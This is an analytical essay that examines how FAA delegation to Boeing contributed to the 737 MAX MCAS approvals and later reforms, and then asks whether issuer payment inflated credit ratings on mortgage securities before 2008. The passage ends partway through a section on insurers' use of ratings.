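Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive and takes pilots away from work. In a contract signed in December 2011, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator sessions. Southwest had firm orders for 200 aircraft and options on 191 more, so a decision by the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group to require simulator training could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

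Teal told the House committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 Boeing managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computer-based airspeed indicator, like the one on the larger 787, that could be compared with the normal one. They did so partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to a simulator training requirement. Boeing had recognised early on that MCAS might lead to the same requirement.

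On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The staff could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

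The request made some sense for the original MCAS, which an airline pilot would almost never have encountered. It was much harder to justify for a system that could activate at low speed. As a result, Boeing's manual did not mention MCAS, even though Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond quickly to an MCAS failure.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cut-out switches. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not mention the switches in his maintenance log entry.

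The same aircraft took off the next day as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. Companies besides Boeing were also at fault. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the sensor. Investigators also found that photographs supposed to show the mechanic's repair were of a different aircraft.

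The FAA responded with a directive to airlines that pointed crews to existing procedures for an unexpected nose-down movement, according to a hearing memo from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2019). On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings after a normal take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed after six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew in total. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

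### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. The charge concerned what Boeing had disclosed to the Aircraft Evaluation Group, Ryan notes, so it covered the evidence behind the training decision but not the decision to rely on one sensor. Boeing admitted responsibility under a deferred prosecution agreement, which let it avoid a trial if it met certain conditions. In 2022 a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only individual prosecutors charged.

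In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal (Michigan Public, 2025). A year later prosecutors proposed to drop the charge under a new agreement, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing (McGraw Hill, *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case*, 2026).

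Judge O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but found that he had no authority to reject it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

Some of the victims' families appealed. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held on 31 March that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The judges attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. The House committee's staff had also blamed the design, Boeing's management and the FAA. In May the court declined to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). On 1 September 2026 a law firm representing some of the families announced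 that payments were starting from a $444.5 million fund set up under the new agreement. An earlier fund of $500 million dated from the 2021 settlement.

Boeing never stood trial, so no jury examined the prosecutors' account of what the company had told the FAA. Under the final agreement, Boeing committed another $1.1 billion to fines, payments to victims' families and improvements in its safety and quality work. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing can choose its compliance consultant and will not have an independent monitor.

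## Was delegation to Boeing the cause, and what has been done since?

Delegation to Boeing contributed to the approval of MCAS, but probably less because it let Boeing make the decision than because it left FAA engineers ignorant of what the agency was approving. If so, taking the compliance findings back from Boeing's employees may not be a sufficient remedy, because an FAA engineer with the same documents might have approved the same system.

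Official inquiries disagreed about whether delegation was the cause. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that excessive delegation had eroded FAA oversight and public safety, and they blamed regulatory capture for the weak oversight. They pointed to cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request, including disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Neither dispute involved MCAS, but Carpenter and Moss, who want proof of what the industry did before anyone diagnoses capture, might accept such cases as evidence.

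Five aviation experts appointed by Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao, the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, defended delegation. Their *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) endorsed the FAA's choices about how closely to involve itself in each part of the project, and warned that dismantling the system could endanger the safety gains of recent decades. But the committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and its instructions ruled out a technical evaluation of the aircraft or of the assumptions behind its approval. It could establish whether people had followed the procedure, but it was badly placed to discover that Boeing had kept an alarming simulator result to itself. The day after the report came out, Senator Maria Cantwell objected that it "falls short" in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee,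 *Cantwell to Chao* (2020).

The Transportation Department's inspector general took a position between these two. The auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, HSToday reported. Two leading House Republicans had already blamed the assumptions rather than the process, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*. The House committee's Democratic staff replied, in effect, that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the rules need fixing. That is a good argument for changing the system, but it doesn't show that delegation was what failed.

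Defenders of the system also cite its safety record. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger fatality. This is strong evidence that flying on a US airline was safe, but much weaker evidence about delegation. The figure excludes both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign. The record also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and many of the aircraft were older than the ODA programme, which the FAA did not have fully in place until 2009. Boeing used its ODA to certify the 787 and the MAX, and the FAA grounded both, the 787 in 2013 after its batteries caught fire. Two designs are too few to judge delegation by, and the House staff accept that the ODA programme does not explain all the problems with either.

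### If the FAA had kept the MCAS review

The FAA kept the review of MCAS for itself for most of the project and handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process, Insurance Journal reported. The Special Committee counts those years of FAA review in the system's favour. But FAA engineers still did not understand MCAS after the agency had been formally responsible for it for years, which is a reason to doubt that keeping the work at the FAA would have been enough.

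The best explanation comes from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The team spent two weeks reviewing Boeing's certification files. Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of papers written for the previous 737, and had not updated its certification plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, while the detailed analysis and some important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files. The team concluded that an FAA specialist could not have learned from the submitted documents how MCAS was built, which signals it relied on or how far it could move the stabiliser.

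Even so, the team believed that FAA involvement "would likely have resulted in design changes" that improved safety. Both conclusions can be true if involvement means following the design as it develops, not just judging the paperwork at the end. An engineer who had worked on MCAS from the start would have had several chances to ask how many sensors it used. Events after the Lion Air crash offer some support for this, although the crash had already drawn attention to MCAS. FAA certification engineers then reviewed the system in detail, some of them seeing a full picture of it for the first time, and Boeing was redesigning the software under FAA supervision when the second aircraft crashed.

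An FAA engineer could also have accepted Boeing's hazard rating in good faith by trusting the FAA's own guidance on pilots' reaction times. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team could not find out what that guidance was based on. One of its figures, three seconds, dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took much longer to react than the guidance allowed, even to events they expected.

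Before MCAS, the FAA had missed a serious gap in Boeing's safety assessment of the 787 battery. After the battery fires, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not considered the most severe effects of such a fire and that the FAA had not noticed this in its review. If the FAA had kept the review of MCAS instead of delegating it to Boeing, it might well have caught the reliance on a single sensor, which violates a basic principle of aircraft design. It would have been less likely to catch Boeing's optimistic assumptions about how pilots would respond.

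On this evidence, the ODA programme did more harm by changing how Boeing's representatives communicated with the FAA than by increasing the number of tasks delegated to Boeing. Under Boeing's ODA procedures, authorized representatives could no longer take questions straight to FAA specialists and had to try to resolve them within the company first. They could contact the FAA only to understand an approved method of showing compliance, and then had to give the company a summary of the conversation. The FAA had wanted such a buffer, partly to reduce inquiries to its technical staff.

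The team did not object to delegation as such. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the team wrote that, with adequate oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety".

### How an overseer loses its expertise

Adequate oversight depends on having enough staff. In 2019 the FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff to oversee about 1,500 Boeing designees. Of those staff, 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. The FAA assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work.

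Comparing 24 FAA engineers with 1,500 Boeing designees slightly overstates the imbalance. The Special Committee counted 1,399 designees, 395 of whom worked on manufacturing. That leaves about 42 engineering designees for each FAA engineer. The FAA engineers had to audit Boeing's work and also make the findings the FAA had not delegated.

A shortage like this can reinforce itself. An agency with too few engineers delegates more findings. Its engineers then spend less time working through designs and learn less about new technology, so they become worse at judging which features are critical and at challenging the company's analysis. On the next project, the company's specialists look better qualified to do the work, and the agency delegates more.

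The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found signs of this cycle. It wrote that the office's engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance because they had been so little involved. It also urged the FAA to employ enough experienced engineers that a shortage would not determine which findings it delegated. But the team could not establish how experienced the engineers were, and it did not measure whether their skills had declined. The cycle is a plausible account of what happened to the FAA, but the evidence for it is mainly the judgement of people who knew the work.

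Three unions representing FAA engineers and other staff described part of the problem in February 2017, a month before the agency approved the MAX, when they objected to managers about a planned reorganisation. They wrote that the Boeing office concentrated on meeting Boeing's certification needs and gave few resources to oversight. They said the plan would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60% and replace early scrutiny with audits after approval. They thought such audits would rarely find an unsafe design, so the FAA would discover the fault only after large numbers of the aircraft were in service.

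The unions had jobs to protect, but they made their prediction before either crash, which makes it more impressive than the many similar opinions that followed. The FAA carried out the reorganisation in July 2017, after it had approved MCAS, so the reorganisation can't explain that approval.

A later survey found the same worries among FAA staff, one of whom compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, invited all 7,147 members of the FAA's aviation safety organisation to take part between October 2019 and February 2020. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 54% of respondents thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately, and 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions.

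Only 25% of the staff responded, after two crashes and months of bad publicity, so the percentages may overstate the discontent. Most respondents (71%) believed that their immediate manager supported safety, and the complaints were mostly about people higher up.

### Recertification and the 2020 law

After the crashes, the FAA was much more directly involved in the MAX's return to service. But the Senate Commerce Committee's staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced at least one FAA simulator test of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, apparently with the help of an FAA test pilot. The finding came from a wider investigation to which 57 whistleblowers contributed information. One of them had informally tested three crews in a simulator of the previous 737, which had no MCAS. All three crews recovered, but they took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify a runaway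 stabiliser, which Boeing had assumed would take four.

Three crews are a tiny sample, and the Senate staff had trouble getting evidence about the official test. The FAA let them interview ten of the 21 employees they asked for and did not fully answer more than half of their written requests. If their conclusion is right, though, it is evidence against the view that the FAA need only do its own testing, because the FAA ran this test itself, on the assumption that had failed, while the whole industry was watching.

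In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including the ways it can fail. House staff had argued that Boeing's silence about the slow simulator response showed the need for a duty to disclose. The Act also gives the FAA a say in who becomes an authorized representative and forbids companies to stop representatives from contacting FAA staff. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to report what the more powerful MCAS could do, but whether anyone noticed the missing failure analysis would still have depended on the expertise of whoever read the report.

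The Act also required an expert panel to examine the ODA programme. The panel reported in February 2024 with 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA agreed with all of them in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) and said it was tracking the completion of each. The FAA can't tell from a list of completed recommendations whether representatives feel freer to speak. Repeating Boeing's 2016 survey on undue pressure would measure this more directly.

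### The door plug

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody was seriously hurt. The plug had been installed improperly, and its design was not at fault, so the failure concerned how Boeing built aircraft rather than how the FAA approved the model.

The inspector general then audited the FAA's supervision of Boeing's 737 and 787 production lines and judged it "not effective". According to FLYING's *DOT Audit*, the FAA had no effective system for overseeing individual Boeing factories and had not assessed whether Boeing's safety management system worked. The Special Committee had wanted the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks. The FAA accepted all 16 of the auditors' recommendations.

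The accident also bears on the dispute about delegation, because FAA inspectors had cleared the nearly new Alaska Airlines aircraft. Each newly built aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that this particular aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA had withdrawn Boeing's authority to issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019. The FAA's final check did not prevent the accident, probably because a finished cabin wall hides a badly fitted plug.

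### Certificates in alternating weeks

In 2022 the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing certificates for the 787, because of production quality problems. On 29 September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some certificates for both models again. The FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates in alternate weeks, which would free FAA inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly.

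In July 2026 the FAA (2026) reported that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or FAA staff issued the certificates. From 20 July it let Boeing issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, while continuing its own inspections and audits.

This was a better test than regulators usually run before trusting a company. The aircraft in both groups came from the same factories in the same months, so a change of supplier or a batch of new mechanics would have affected both about equally. Such changes could have distorted a comparison of Boeing's record in one year with the FAA's in another. If Boeing's representatives had routinely approved aircraft with ordinary defects, comparing the alternating weeks would have had a fair chance of revealing it.

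How much the comparison shows depends on what the FAA counted, which it did not explain in its announcement. If the findings were defects recorded by whoever issued the certificate, similar numbers suggest that Boeing's people were about as strict as the FAA's. If FAA auditors recorded them separately, similar numbers suggest that the quality of the aircraft did not depend on who issued the certificate. The FAA also did not say how many aircraft were involved or how large a difference it would have accepted. Boeing knew which weeks it was issuing certificates and had a strong reason to be careful in those weeks, because it wanted its full authority back.

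Rare faults are harder to detect. Suppose each side certified 200 aircraft and one aircraft in 1,000 had a fault as serious as the loose door plug. Even if Boeing's representatives missed every such fault, there would be an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that none of their 200 aircraft had one, so the comparison would most likely have looked just as reassuring.

It provides even less evidence about new designs. A person issuing an airworthiness certificate checks whether an aircraft matches the approved design. The approved design included a working AOA Disagree alert, so an FAA inspector who tested the inoperative alert might have found the problem. But MCAS's dependence on one sensor was part of the approved design, so an aircraft could match that design and still be dangerous.

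The FAA could not run the same experiment on design approvals either. A factory completes many aircraft a month, but the FAA approves a new model only once. Every aircraft of that model shares any mistake in the design, and the mistake may not show for years. The nearest equivalent would be for FAA and Boeing engineers to rate the possible failures of the same system before either group saw the other's ratings. To do this for MCAS, the FAA's engineers would first have needed a full description of the system.

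## Did payment by issuers inflate credit ratings before 2008?

Payment by issuers probably inflated credit ratings before 2008, but it was not the main reason so many ratings failed at once. The agencies' models greatly underestimated how many home loans would default together, so even strict use of the models would have produced far too many top grades. The two causes are connected, because agencies earning record fees with lenient models had little reason to pay for better ones.

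A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay, expressed as a letter grade from AAA for the safest bonds down to C. Grades of BBB− and above count as investment grade, and bonds with lower grades are often called junk. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue about 98% of all ratings by some accounts, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The seller of a bond, called the issuer, chooses and pays the agencies that rate it.

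### Why a rating had value even if nobody believed it

US federal and state regulators began writing bond ratings into their rules in the 1930s to control what banks could invest in, and financial authorities revived and extended the practice in the early 1970s (Moreau 2007). By the 2000s, the ratings of a bank's investments helped determine how much capital (owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything) it had to hold. Some pension funds could not buy junk bonds, and insurers, stockbrokers and money market funds faced similar restrictions.

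Under such rules, a buyer can profit from a high rating without believing it. Suppose an insurer must hold $1 of capital for every $100 of AAA bonds and $10 for every $100 of junk. Even if it thinks a particular AAA bond is as risky as junk, it needs $9 less capital per $100 to hold that bond than to hold one rated junk. If the bond also pays more interest than other AAA bonds, the insurer may prefer it. The seller and the buyer both gain from the generous rating, while the policyholders, who may later suffer for it, have no part in the deal.

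Regulators had little power to correct a bad rating. Before 2006 no government agency routinely examined the rating agencies. Congress then told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to examine them, but barred it from regulating the substance of their models. Investors could not easily hold the agencies liable for inaccurate ratings either, because courts accepted the agencies' argument that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. The FAA, by contrast, could always take back a finding it had delegated to Boeing.

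### How issuers came to pay

Before the crash of 1929, rating agencies sold subscriptions to investors. Investors then lost interest, partly because the agencies had failed to foresee the fall in bond prices, and the business stagnated for decades. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974, as Jiang, Stanford and Xie recount in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011).

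The older model also had weaknesses. A subscriber can share a rating with people who have not paid for it, and a large investor may be as unhappy as the issuer when an agency downgrades a bond the investor already owns. Moody's chief credit officer complained in 2007 that accurate ratings had "surprisingly few friends", because issuers wanted high ratings and investors didn't want downgrades.

Issuer payment became more dangerous when agencies started to earn much of their money from structured securities. A structured security is backed by a pool of loans and cut into slices that bear losses in a fixed order. A few investment banks arranged large numbers of these securities and could move all that business elsewhere, which gave them more influence over an agency than a manufacturer that sells an occasional bond. The three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002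 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities, according to the subcommittee's chairman in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010).

### Turning risky loans into AAA securities

In a hypothetical example, a bank pools 100 risky home loans of equal size. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and, to keep the arithmetic simple, a loan that defaults pays nothing. The bank cuts the pool into three slices. The bottom slice absorbs the first 15 defaults and the middle slice the next five. The top slice, the remaining 80% of the pool, loses money only if more than 20 loans default.

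If the loans default independently, about ten will fail, and the chance that more than 20 will fail is about 0.08%. S&P reported in 2007 that 0.04% of its AAA mortgage securities had defaulted, so the top slice nearly deserves an AAA rating. The bank has made a very safe security out of bad loans without deceiving anyone.

Now suppose that defaults depend on house prices. Nine times out of ten, prices hold up and each loan has a 7% chance of defaulting. One time in ten, prices fall and the chance rises to 37%. The average is still 10%, so an analyst would see no change in any single loan. But when prices fall, about 37 loans default together and the top slice almost always loses money, on average about a fifth of its value. This raises the slice's chance of a loss from 0.08% to about 10%.

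Banks also pooled slices of earlier securities into a new security called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). Suppose a CDO holds the middle slices of 100 pools like this one. If defaults are independent, each middle slice has about a 4% chance of losing anything. The bank can create a new top slice, worth 88% of the CDO, that loses money only if more than 12 of the 100 middle slices fail. The chance of that is about 0.02%. But if house prices fall everywhere, nearly every pool has more than 20 defaults, which makes the middle slices and the CDO's top slice worthless.

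| Security | Chance of a loss, independent defaults | Chance of a loss, housing bust one time in ten | Typical loss in a bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top slice of one pool | 0.08% | 10% | About a fifth |
| Middle slice of one pool | 4% | 10% | Everything |
| Top slice of the CDO | 0.02% | 10% | Everything |

The agencies did allow for some tendency of loans to fail together, but not enough. The former head of S&P's CDO group told Senate investigators that S&P's model had put the correlation between mortgage securities at 40 out of 100, and that the crisis showed it should have been 80 or 90. Both S&P's and Moody's CDO models also used the existing ratings of the mortgage securities inside a CDO without reassessing them, so any mistake in those ratings carried over into the CDO's rating.

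The agencies also depended on the sellers for facts about the loans. The bank arranging a deal supplied a "loan tape", usually a spreadsheet with details such as each loan's size and the borrower's credit score, and an analyst fed it into the model. The model could not verify a borrower's stated income. The lender's quality would have been a useful clue, but S&P did not analyse lenders during these years, and Moody's began building such analysis into its model only in December 2006.

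In January 2007 an S&P analyst asked two senior colleagues whether loans from Fremont, a lender with a poor record, needed special treatment in a Goldman Sachs deal. One said no. The other asked only whether the credit scores were current, and told the analyst to go ahead after hearing that they were. Levin told the hearing that both agencies gave AAA ratings to five slices of securities backed by Fremont loans that spring and later cut all five to junk. An S&P email from November 2007 says of reviewing lenders, "Should have been doing this all along." The email is listed among the exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010).

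### The downgrades

Moody's and S&P began mass downgrades of mortgage securities in July 2007. By February 2010 they had cut to junk most of the AAA securities issued in the last years of the boom. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* gives the share cut to junk by year of issue and type of loan. Subprime loans went to borrowers with weak credit and prime loans to borrowers with good credit.

| Year of issue | AAA subprime securities later cut to junk | AAA fixed-rate prime securities later cut to junk |
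|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 11% | 3% |
| 2005 | 53% | 39% |
| 2006 | 93% | 81% |
| 2007 | 91% | 92% |

These figures show that the original ratings were nearly useless for predicting which securities from 2006 and 2007 would be downgraded. They do not measure investors' losses, because a downgrade is a revised forecast.

The table also suggests that issuer payment alone does not explain the failures. Issuers paid for ratings in both 2004 and 2006, but the failure rate for subprime securities was about eight times higher for those from 2006, partly because borrowers from 2004 had more time to build equity in their homes before prices fell. The prime figures also suggest that falling house prices contributed, because they hurt good borrowers as well as bad ones.

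### What the agencies' staff wrote

The internal messages are the best evidence that the wish to keep customers affected the analysis. In 2004 S&P staff lamented that they had lost a large Japanese mortgage deal to Moody's by demanding at least 10% more protection against losses, and they wanted to address the problem before the next deals. In March 2005 an S&P research director wrote that a new model could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the figures for riskier loans "to preserve market share". In 2006 a UBS banker who had heard that S&P was planning a stricter method warned that it would "kill your resi biz", meaning S&P's business in rating home-loan securities.

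In rating shopping, a seller asks several agencies for a view and buys only the most favourable rating. Witnesses from both agencies confirmed to the subcommittee that this happened. An agency published its ratings only after the issuer had accepted them, so investors didn't see the less favourable opinions that a seller had turned down. A regulator is in the same position when it sees one passed test and doesn't know about the failed ones.

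Banks also pressured individual analysts. Richard Michalek, a lawyer at Moody's, testified that several banks had asked for someone else to work on their deals because he examined the deals too closely, and his former manager confirmed this. A senior Moody's manager admitted removing analysts from banks' deals. She said she did it to protect the analysts from abuse, but she could not recall ever barring an abusive banker.

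An S&P rating from April 2007 shows how analysts can favour a customer without breaking any rule. A UBS banker wanted a quick rating for a CDO called Vertical but would not model its cash flows in the way S&P required. A senior S&P director wrote, "Deals likely not to perform." One slice then failed S&P's test by a hundredth of a percentage point. The analysts tried several ways to make it pass, and after another day they found a mistake in the model that had made the test too harsh. The slice passed once they corrected it. The mistake may have been real, but people who look for errors only when a deal fails will miss the errors that help deals pass. Six months later Moody's cut all but one of Vertical's slices to junk.

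The agencies' treatment of old ratings is harder to excuse. In 2006 both agencies revised their models for subprime securities and concluded that new deals needed 30% to 40% more protection. Neither used the new models to retest the securities it had already rated, many of which contained the same kinds of loans. They told the subcommittee that the borrowers' actual payments were a better guide than a model. That argument is reasonable for loans with a long record, but many of these loans were less than a year old. Several S&P managers and analysts told the investigators that the real reasons were staff shortages and fear of disrupting the market.

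Investigators chose these messages from a very large collection, and this kind of selection can mislead the investigators themselves. For example, the subcommittee's exhibits included an email in which Merrill Lynch agreed to a higher fee on the assumption that Moody's would work towards "some middle ground" on the ratings. The day before the hearing, the subcommittee learned of a longer version, in which Moody's replied that its analysis should be independent of the fee, and Levin disclosed this at the hearing. The messages show that some staff felt commercial pressure and sometimes gave way to it, but not how often this happened or how much it raised the average rating.

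### What happened when S&P changed who paid

To isolate the effect of payment, Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared Moody's and S&P ratings of the same bonds. This removes most differences in bond quality. From 1970 to 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

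The increase also followed the pattern that a conflict of interest would predict. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that were expected to bring it larger fees or had lower credit quality, whose issuers had the most to gain from a better grade. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have raised other ratings too.

For ordinary corporate bonds in the 1970s, issuer payment raised ratings but may also have made them more informative. A company that pays an agency may also show it private information, and some of S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low because it lacked that information. Consistent with this, the more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher company profits, and agencies became relatively better at predicting default after they started charging issuers.

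### Studies of structured securities

That defence is harder to apply to structured securities, because their more generous ratings turned out to be less accurate. *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2010) compared mortgage securities from large and small issuers between 2000 and 2006. Large issuers had a greater share of each deal rated AAA, as would be expected if agencies favoured valuable customers. The prices of their securities also fell further than those of small issuers when the market turned, which suggests that better loans did not explain the higher ratings. The difference in price falls was concentrated in securities from 2004 to 2006, the height of the boom.

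In a companion paper, *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, the same economists found that buyers had partly recognized that the ratings were inflated. During the boom, large issuers had to offer higher interest than small ones on similar slices with the same grade. But capital rules referred only to the letter grade, so a bank or insurer could collect the extra interest and still treat the security as AAA.

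Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with those implied by a leading agency's main model. Good reasons to depart from the model, such as a skilled manager or better legal protection for investors, explained little of the difference. The agency tended to make its largest upward adjustments to the CDOs that would have had the smallest AAA slices under the model, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

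In the working-paper version, which covers CDOs from 1997 to 2007, Griffin and Tang estimated that the average AAA slice was 12.1% larger than the agency's model implied. If the model supported $500 million of AAA securities, the agency would have allowed about $560 million. The model's unadjusted output was also more accurate than the final ratings, so analysts' judgement made the ratings less accurate on average. This is hard to explain if the analysts were aiming only for accuracy.

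Competition between agencies seems to have made this worse, though perhaps not mainly through ratings shopping. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA slices of CDOs were more likely to default when both Moody's and S&P had rated them than when only one had. If sellers had simply picked the agency that erred more in their favour, the slices with one rating should have been riskier. The agencies often disagreed considerably about asset quality and the risk of simultaneous defaults, yet they typically approved AAA slices of the same size. This suggests that the stricter agency often moved towards its rival's answer to keep the deal, in which case the second rating gave little reassurance.

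The evidence about competition is less settled for corporate bonds. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. As competition from Fitch increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default and agreed less closely with the interest rates investors demanded.

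However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were already changing for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the question with controls for this and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The case that competition inflated ratings is therefore much stronger for structured securities, where a bank could take dozens of deals to another agency.

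### Were bad models the real cause?

The agencies' main defence is that house prices fell further than almost anyone had expected. Their models were based mostly on data from years of rising prices, when few borrowers had the new kinds of risky loan. An agency could have made this mistake whoever paid for its ratings.

The size of the adjustments that Griffin and Tang found supports this defence. In the invented pool above, the top slice contained 80 loans. If that slice was 12.1% too large, the correct size was about 71 loans, with a cushion of 29. A bust with 37 defaults would still have exceeded that cushion. An agency that followed its model would have issued fewer AAA ratings, but most of them would probably still have failed.

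*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, a commentary from stories.finance, points out that banks issued almost no subprime securities between July 2007 and June 2009, so S&P had almost no new deals to win in that market. It argues that S&P still kept erroneously high ratings on old securities, even though intense public attention gave it every reason to correct them. This is some evidence that S&P did not know how to rate them accurately. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because issuers also paid annual monitoring fees and S&P had an interest in not admitting how wrong its original ratings had been.

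Issuer payment alone is not enough to cause a collapse in ratings. Issuers paid for corporate ratings too, and those held up much better in the crisis, as did many securities backed by loans other than home loans. Securities backed by home loans accounted for 64% of all downgrades of structured securities in 2007 and 2008. An agency rating an established manufacturer can draw on decades of data about similar companies, and outsiders can check the rating against published accounts and the share price. A CDO had no such history, and the bank that designed it could keep resizing the slices until it got the ratings it wanted.

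But payment by issuers may also help explain why the models stayed bad. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its main mortgage model from 2002 to 2006, while its revenue was growing rapidly. S&P did buy data, including records of 2.9 million loans in 2005, but Frank Raiter, who ran its mortgage ratings until that year, told the subcommittee that management would not pay for the staff to use it properly. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* quotes his explanation that S&P already rated at times 92% or more of mortgage deals, so a better model "would not add to S&P's revenues".

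S&P disputed this and said it had made concerted efforts to analyse the data. Raiter had left the company and had a reputation to protect. But Raiter's explanation fits the delays in adopting stricter models. For example, S&P had a CDO model nearly ready in the summer of 2005 but took more than another year to introduce it. No study has measured how much more accurate the models would have been if someone else had paid. If Raiter is right, issuer payment did more damage by discouraging research than by influencing analysts on particular deals.

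### Dodd-Frank and the plan to assign agencies

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and find other ways to judge creditworthiness. This addressed the demand for inflated ratings rather than who paid for them. If a AAA rating no longer reduces the capital a bank needs, the bank has less reason to want a rating it doesn't believe. But regulators then need another measure of risk, and banks have a stake in their own estimates too. Partnoy argued in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017) that serious problems remained.

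The Senate had also voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new structured security. The issuer would still have paid the agency but would not have chosen it. In the final Act, Congress instead told the SEC to study the idea and to adopt it unless the SEC found a better alternative. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never adopted the scheme. Issuers still choose and pay their agencies, so assignment remains untested in the United States, although experiments elsewhere offer some evidence on whether it would work.

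### Private ratings held by insurers

Dodd-Frank's instruction did not apply to the states, which regulate American insurers. Their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Under its "filing exemption", an insurer can use an approved agency's rating to determine how much capital it must hold against a bond, without having the NAIC's own analysts assess the bond.

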